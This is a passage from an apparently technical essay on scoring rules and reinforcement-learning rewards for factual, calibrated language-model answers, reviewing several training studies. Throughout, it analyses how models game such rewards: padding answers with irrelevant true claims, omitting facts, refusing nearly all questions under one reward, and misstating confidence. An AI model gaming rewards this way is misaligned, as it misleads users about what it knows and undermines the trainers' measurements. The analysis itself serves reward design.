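Other ways of adjusting a score do change the best report. The table gives examples, worked out for the chemist's claims.

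| Adjustment | Model's probability | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the baseline's score | 50% (prize) | 50% |
| Multiply the score by a fixed importance weight | 50% (prize) | 50% |
| Count the log score three times if the claim is true | 50% (prize) | 75% |
| Divide the Brier penalty by the baseline's penalty | 50% (prize) | 0.3% |
| Give the log penalty less weight the more probable the forecast made the outcome | 95% (decade) | 75% |

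A grader might give true claims more weight than false ones to reward discoveries. The model would then overstate its confidence, because its score would depend more on how it does when claims are true. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, warns that some weights make a proper rule improper and describes corrected versions. One of them, the censored likelihood score, adds a term that depends on how much probability the forecast gave to the outcomes of interest.

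Dividing by the baseline's penalty to measure improvement gives a kind of ratio that MacKay warns can also be improper. The reader gave the prize a 5% probability, so their Brier penalty is 0.9025 if the chemist won it and only 0.0025 if she didn't. Dividing by such a small number greatly increases the model's penalty for any confidence in the prize if she didn't win. The model therefore minimizes its expected score by reporting a probability near zero, even though its actual estimate is 50%.

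The last row uses focal loss, which engineers use to give difficult cases more weight when training image classifiers. It multiplies the logarithmic penalty by (1 − u)^γ, where u is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer and γ controls the strength of the effect. The table uses γ = 2, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary logarithmic penalty. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0, because changing the reported probability changes both the logarithmic penalty and its weight. For a yes-or-no claim, the best report is closer to 50% than the true probability is, unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. With more possible answers, the best report can also be overconfident. They also give a formula that recovers the true probability from the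 reported one.

Weights can depend on something else the model submits without causing this problem. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) design a market in which traders submit evidence along with their probabilities. The weight on the logarithmic score depends on the quality of the evidence, not on the stated probability. Once a trader has chosen her evidence, the weight is fixed, so her honest probability is still the best report. The market also pays her for useful evidence even when she agrees with the current probability, and it pays most when the outcome is very uncertain. A grader could use similar weights to reward a model for citing good sources, but it would need a reliable way to judge the sources.

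MacKay points out that even when the underlying score is proper, a bonus for passing a threshold is generally improper, and so is a prize for the top score. While leading his department's 2010 football forecasting tournament with a few matches left, he made his forecasts more cautious than he believed they should be, to protect his lead. A model that earned a bonus only when its total gain passed some target would have a similar reason to misstate its confidence, playing safe when ahead and gambling when behind.

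## What happened when models were trained with these corrections

Researchers have trained models with several partial corrections for claim selection. Some rewards increase with the number of true claims or with relevance, some subtract a penalty for each claim, and some depend on how well the answer meets a checklist. The most useful experiments change one part of the reward at a time, which shows how each part affects the model's choice of claims.

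### Precision, detail and relevance

The training described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers first had it imitate its own most accurate answers, then applied reinforcement learning on about 4,000 synthetic questions. If an answer contains T claims and web searches support F of them, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ,

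where J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, a stronger judge than the one used in training, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
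|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers shorter, although rewarding a plain average might have. One likely reason is the extra 1 in the denominator, which gives very short answers low scores. A single true claim earns only 0.5, while nine true claims earn 0.9. But the win rate fell to 43.5%, and the researchers suspected that some of the added facts were less relevant.

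Adding the detail term improved precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9%. The researchers found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both precision and the claim count. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

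The formula helps explain why the detail term encouraged padding more than it encouraged useful but uncertain claims. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them true. Adding an obvious truth raises the expected reward with or without the detail term. Without the term, adding an uncertain claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 73% likely to be true. Setting λ to 0.01 lowers this cutoff to 72%, and setting it to 0.1 lowers it to about 65%.

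The researchers trained their main model with the relevance term in place of the detail term. Compared with the original model, it had 23.1 points higher precision, made 23% more supported claims, and had a win rate of 54.4%. When all three terms were used, the result depended on their weights. At λ = 0.1, going from 29 to 44 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward, as much as raising the judge's preference rate by 40 percentage points. With this incentive, the model's win rate fell below 50% again.

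The 54.4% is an average over quite different results. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions checked by people, the main model's win rate was 47.1%. The researchers did not have people check the answers, and a general preference for one answer over another doesn't establish that the preferred answer includes the facts the reader needed.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* includes an independent attempt to reproduce this training. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The published rise in precision was from 25.9% to 47.1%. The attempt is weak evidence against the published gains because it used about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

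The researchers trained one version with the relevance term and one without, and found no measurable benefit from including it, which raises doubt about the term. The judge preferred the trained model's answers only about a third of the time, so the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

Luo and colleagues also trained models on a reward of this kind, as a comparison for their own filtering method. The benefit seems to depend on the model. A score that combines precision with the number of supported claims rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for two smaller Qwen models.

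The same reproduction study found a clear case of omission in KnowRL, a method for short questions. Its reward gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected value of 3p − 1, so declining is better whenever p is below two thirds. Several of the reproduction runs ended with the model declining to answer almost every question. On a sample of 500 SimpleQA questions, the number that KnowRL's published model answered correctly fell from nine to two, but its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because it excluded refusals.

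### Rewarding coverage of a checklist

A preference judge's reward can't identify which facts an answer is missing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific reward in *From Refuse to Richness*. For each question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist of required and optional points, and another model merged the two lists. The coverage score gives up to 0.8 for the required points and adds credit for optional ones only when the answer covers everything required.

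The other main term was support, which is 1 if the answer has no unsupported factual sentence and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged over four tests.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Support | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 31% | 42% | 19.9 |
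| Support, checklist | 26% | 48% | 23.0 |
| Support, checklist, relevance | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |
| Checklist | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |

Rewarding only support led the model to leave out information. In early runs with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers shortened so sharply within a few training steps that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. When they rewarded only the checklist, the model covered more points but made many more unsupported statements.

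In the row with detail and relevance, adapted from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the model wrote more factual sentences but covered less of the checklist. The whole decline came from biographies written from memory, where coverage fell from 39% to about 4% under every reward, so the row doesn't show that the model generally replaced important facts with less important ones. On the other three tests, coverage rose from 48% to 55% with detail and relevance, and to 65% with the checklist and relevance. The checklist therefore improved coverage more than the general terms did on those tests, but it didn't help with the task that most resembles the chemist's biography.

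The results for the DeepSeek model are stronger evidence for the checklist. Averaged over all four tests, the two rewards without a checklist cut coverage from 36% to 16% in one case and 22% in the other (the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was which), and roughly halved the number of factual sentences. The two rewards that combined support with the checklist raised coverage to 46%.

But adding the terms together leaves a loophole. An answer loses the whole support reward at its first unsupported sentence, so further guesses bring no extra penalty and might cover more of the checklist. Penalizing each unsupported sentence separately would close this loophole.

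Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built their checklist from the model's own answers. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the important ones that Wikipedia supported. The reward combines the share of the checklist that an answer covers, the share of the covered points that it gets right, and a truthfulness rating for all its claims. They report that training on FActScore consistently sacrificed recall for precision, while their method gave the best balance.

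Such a list can teach a model to state facts that it otherwise mentions only sometimes, but it can't reward a fact that was missing from all eight samples. The correctness term can also lead the model to leave out facts again. Li and colleagues tested a reward without the truthfulness term, with a weight of one third on coverage and two thirds on correctness. Suppose the list has ten facts, and an answer gets five right and none wrong. Under those weights, adding a sixth fact raises the expected score only if the model is at least 77% sure of it.

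### A charge for every claim

The factuality reward from Liu and Wang gives one point for each true claim and subtracts 0.6 for every claim, true or false, so a claim with probability p of being true adds p − 0.6 on average. For the claims about the chemist, that average is 0.40 for her field, 0.35 for the decade, 0.10 for Geneva, 0 for the year and −0.10 for the prize.

The model gets −1 for the whole output unless automatic judges rate it above 0.7 on relevance, verifiability and faithfulness. Verifiability means someone could check each claim on its own, and faithfulness means the claims match the model's preceding reasoning. Liu and Wang added the relevance check because they expected the model to produce true but irrelevant statements without it. None of the checks directly targets repetition, so each paraphrase of the claim about the chemist's field could still earn 0.40.

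On three benchmarks, Liu and Wang's trained Llama 3.1 8B had higher factual precision than the published model from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*: 84.4% against 77.1% on FactBench, 90.2% against 79.4% on LongFact, and 65.9% against 47.1% on biographies. But Liu and Wang's system also removes claims with confidence below 0.8 before writing the final answer, so some of this advantage comes from filtering.

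To measure what the model lost, the researchers compared its precision and recall on reference lists, using penalties from 0 to 1 and several confidence thresholds for the final filter. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best combinations of precision and recall overall. A penalty of 1 made the model too cautious and lowered recall, as the formula predicts, because a true claim then scores 0 and a false one scores −1.

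### Why the joint reward failed

Liu and Wang also tried to train factuality and confidence together. With stated confidence q, charge ε, and z equal to 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, each claim earned

z + 1 − (z − q)² − ε.

For an honest model, the expected value of a claim is 1 + p² − ε. Liu and Wang give no separate charge for these runs, but their main setting is 0.6. At that charge, a claim the model knows is false still earns 0.40 if the model gives it 0% confidence, and the chemist's birth year has an expected value of 0.76 instead of 0. The added Brier term almost defeats the purpose of the charge, because it gives the model up to one point for every claim. Restoring the original 60% cutoff would require a charge of 1.36.

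Precision rose, and about 95% of the model's confidences were above 0.9. The model did not adopt the obvious strategy of stating falsehoods at 0% confidence. A known truth still scored a full point more than a known falsehood, so the model gained more by replacing a false claim with a true one than by giving it 0% confidence.

The table shows results on FactBench. "Ranking" is the chance that a true claim gets higher confidence than a false one. The number of samples is how many answers per prompt were compared during training.

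| Training | Precision | Calibration error | Squared error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before confidence training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 60.5% |
| Joint reward, 4 samples | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 60.8% |
| Joint reward, 8 samples | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 61.2% |
| Joint reward, 16 samples | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 62.0% |
| Joint reward, 16 samples, reweighted | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 62.1% |
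| Confidence reward only, reweighted | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 60.2% |
| Preference pairs with fixed claims | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 64.8% |
| The same, then the factuality reward | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 66.7% |

Liu and Wang give two explanations for the poor ranking. The first is that true claims come to outnumber false ones during training, which pushes the model towards high confidence in everything. I think this is incomplete, because under the Brier score a model that can't tell its true claims from its false ones should still report their average accuracy, about 84%. But the penalty for overconfidence is small here, since reporting 95% for a claim that is 84% likely to be true loses only about 0.012 points on average.

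Giving false claims more weight to correct the imbalance barely changed the ranking, and it also makes the rule improper. If 80% of claims are true and the weights give true and false claims equal total weight, the best report for a claim with an 80% chance of being true is 50%.

Their second explanation is that the sampled answers made different claims, which obscured the calibration signal. Replacing a confident false claim with a confident true one gains 2 points, far more than most adjustments to confidence. In their training records, the calibration reward closely followed the factuality reward, as it would if both mainly reflected how many claims were true. Rewarding confidence alone didn't solve the problem, because the claims still varied between sampled answers.

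The difficulty may depend on the size of the rewards. LoVeC, which also let the claims vary, did improve confidence scores on fixed text. Under its reward, lowering the confidence of a confidently stated falsehood gains nearly as much as replacing the falsehood with a truth, whereas under Liu and Wang's joint reward it gains only half as much as the replacement.

### Training confidence on the same claims

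The version that worked better used Liu and Wang's pairs of answers, which made the same claims with different confidences. They sampled four outputs for a prompt and chose the one with the worst Brier score. A larger model was shown which of that output's claims web searches supported, then rewrote the output's confidences and the reasoning behind them. Training made the model more likely to produce the corrected version than the original.

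If the original confidences are qᵢ and the corrected ones are rᵢ, the difference in Brier reward between the two versions is

Σ[(zᵢ − qᵢ)² − (zᵢ − rᵢ)²].

The rewards for true claims, the constants and the deductions all cancel, so only the confidences count. Liu and Wang then trained factuality with a separate reward, which they applied only to the words of the claims so that it wouldn't directly change how the model expressed confidence.

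Training on the preference pairs raised the ranking measure from 60.5% to 64.8% but worsened squared error from 0.200 to 0.214. Even after the final stage, squared error was higher than in the joint run with eight samples. This may be because a preference pair records which version is better but not by how much, so this training lacks the guarantee of a proper scoring rule. Liu and Wang put more weight on ranking because a constant forecast, like Brier's daily 30%, can be well calibrated without helping anyone decide which claims to remove.

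Keeping the claims fixed matters more than aiming at calibration. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes training a model with a logarithmic reward for confidence, without aiming to improve the reports. In the sentence-level version, the model writes both the sentences and their confidences, so the reward could still favour sentences that are easier to judge.

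### Rewarding confidence across questions

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* bases its reward directly on ranking, for questions with a single answer. The trainer pools several hundred answers to different questions and sorts them by confidence. It then finds the confidence threshold τ that accepts as many answers as possible while keeping their error rate within a chosen limit, such as 5%. A right answer with confidence q earns |q − τ|ᵏ if q is above τ and loses that amount if q is below. A wrong answer has the opposite signs. With τ = 0.5 and k = 2, a right answer at 70% confidence earns 0.04 and a wrong one loses 0.04.

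The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with several error limits at once and added rewards for using a wide range of confidences. On three mathematics tests, the model could answer an average of 42.4% of questions with an error rate of at most 5%, compared with 0.8% after training with the reward from Damani and colleagues. Accuracy over all questions was 73.1% in both cases. On HotpotQA, the share was 74.7%, compared with 34.7%.

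The 0.8% exaggerates how poor the older confidences were. That model expressed its confidence in only a few round numbers, and if more than 5% of the answers at its highest confidence are wrong, no threshold can meet the 5% limit. The gains also varied between models. With Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model, the share on mathematics rose only from 0% to 0.7%.

This reward isn't proper. If the threshold stays fixed, a model whose answer has probability p of being right expects a reward of 2p − 1 times an amount that rises with its stated confidence q. It therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting 100% when p is above one half and 0% when p is below. The rewards for varied confidences help prevent this. Removing the reward that spreads confidences over the whole range cut the mathematics figure from 42.4% to 20.1%, while removing the Brier term cut it only to 40.3%. The resulting confidences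 can be good for sorting answers without being accurate probabilities.

Applying the method to claims that a model chooses itself would bring back padding. Suppose two of an answer's five claims are false. Adding 35 obvious truths would lower the error rate to 5%, and the answer would then meet the limit with all five original claims still in it. The experiments avoided this because the questions were fixed.

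### Which term stopped which behaviour

Most of these terms reduced one problem and left another, or made it worse.

| Behaviour | Training that reduced it | Training that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Checklist combined with support | Support alone; credit for declining |
| Padding | Relevance judge with little or no weight on detail | Detail without relevance |
| False claims | Precision or support; a charge per claim | Checklist alone |
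| Poor ranking of claims by confidence | Preference pairs with fixed claims | Joint correctness and Brier reward |
| Narrowing | Not tested | Not tested |

The evidence on padding is the least certain, because it comes mainly from a judge's overall preferences and the relevance term showed no benefit in the short reproduction. None of these experiments compared claims with what a reader already expected, so none tested a reward for information beyond that baseline.

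Narrowing could also account for some of the gains in precision. Liu and Wang wrote an example about the labour unrest before Chicago's Haymarket riot of 1886 to teach their output format. In it, the claim that police killed two demonstrators has 40% confidence and the claim that they killed several has 95%, and the final answer includes only the second. With a charge of 0.6, stating the exact number would lose 0.20 on average and stating "several" would gain 0.35. The vaguer claim is a reasonable choice at those confidences, but it would still score higher if the model were 90% sure of the exact number, and measured precision would rise in the same way.
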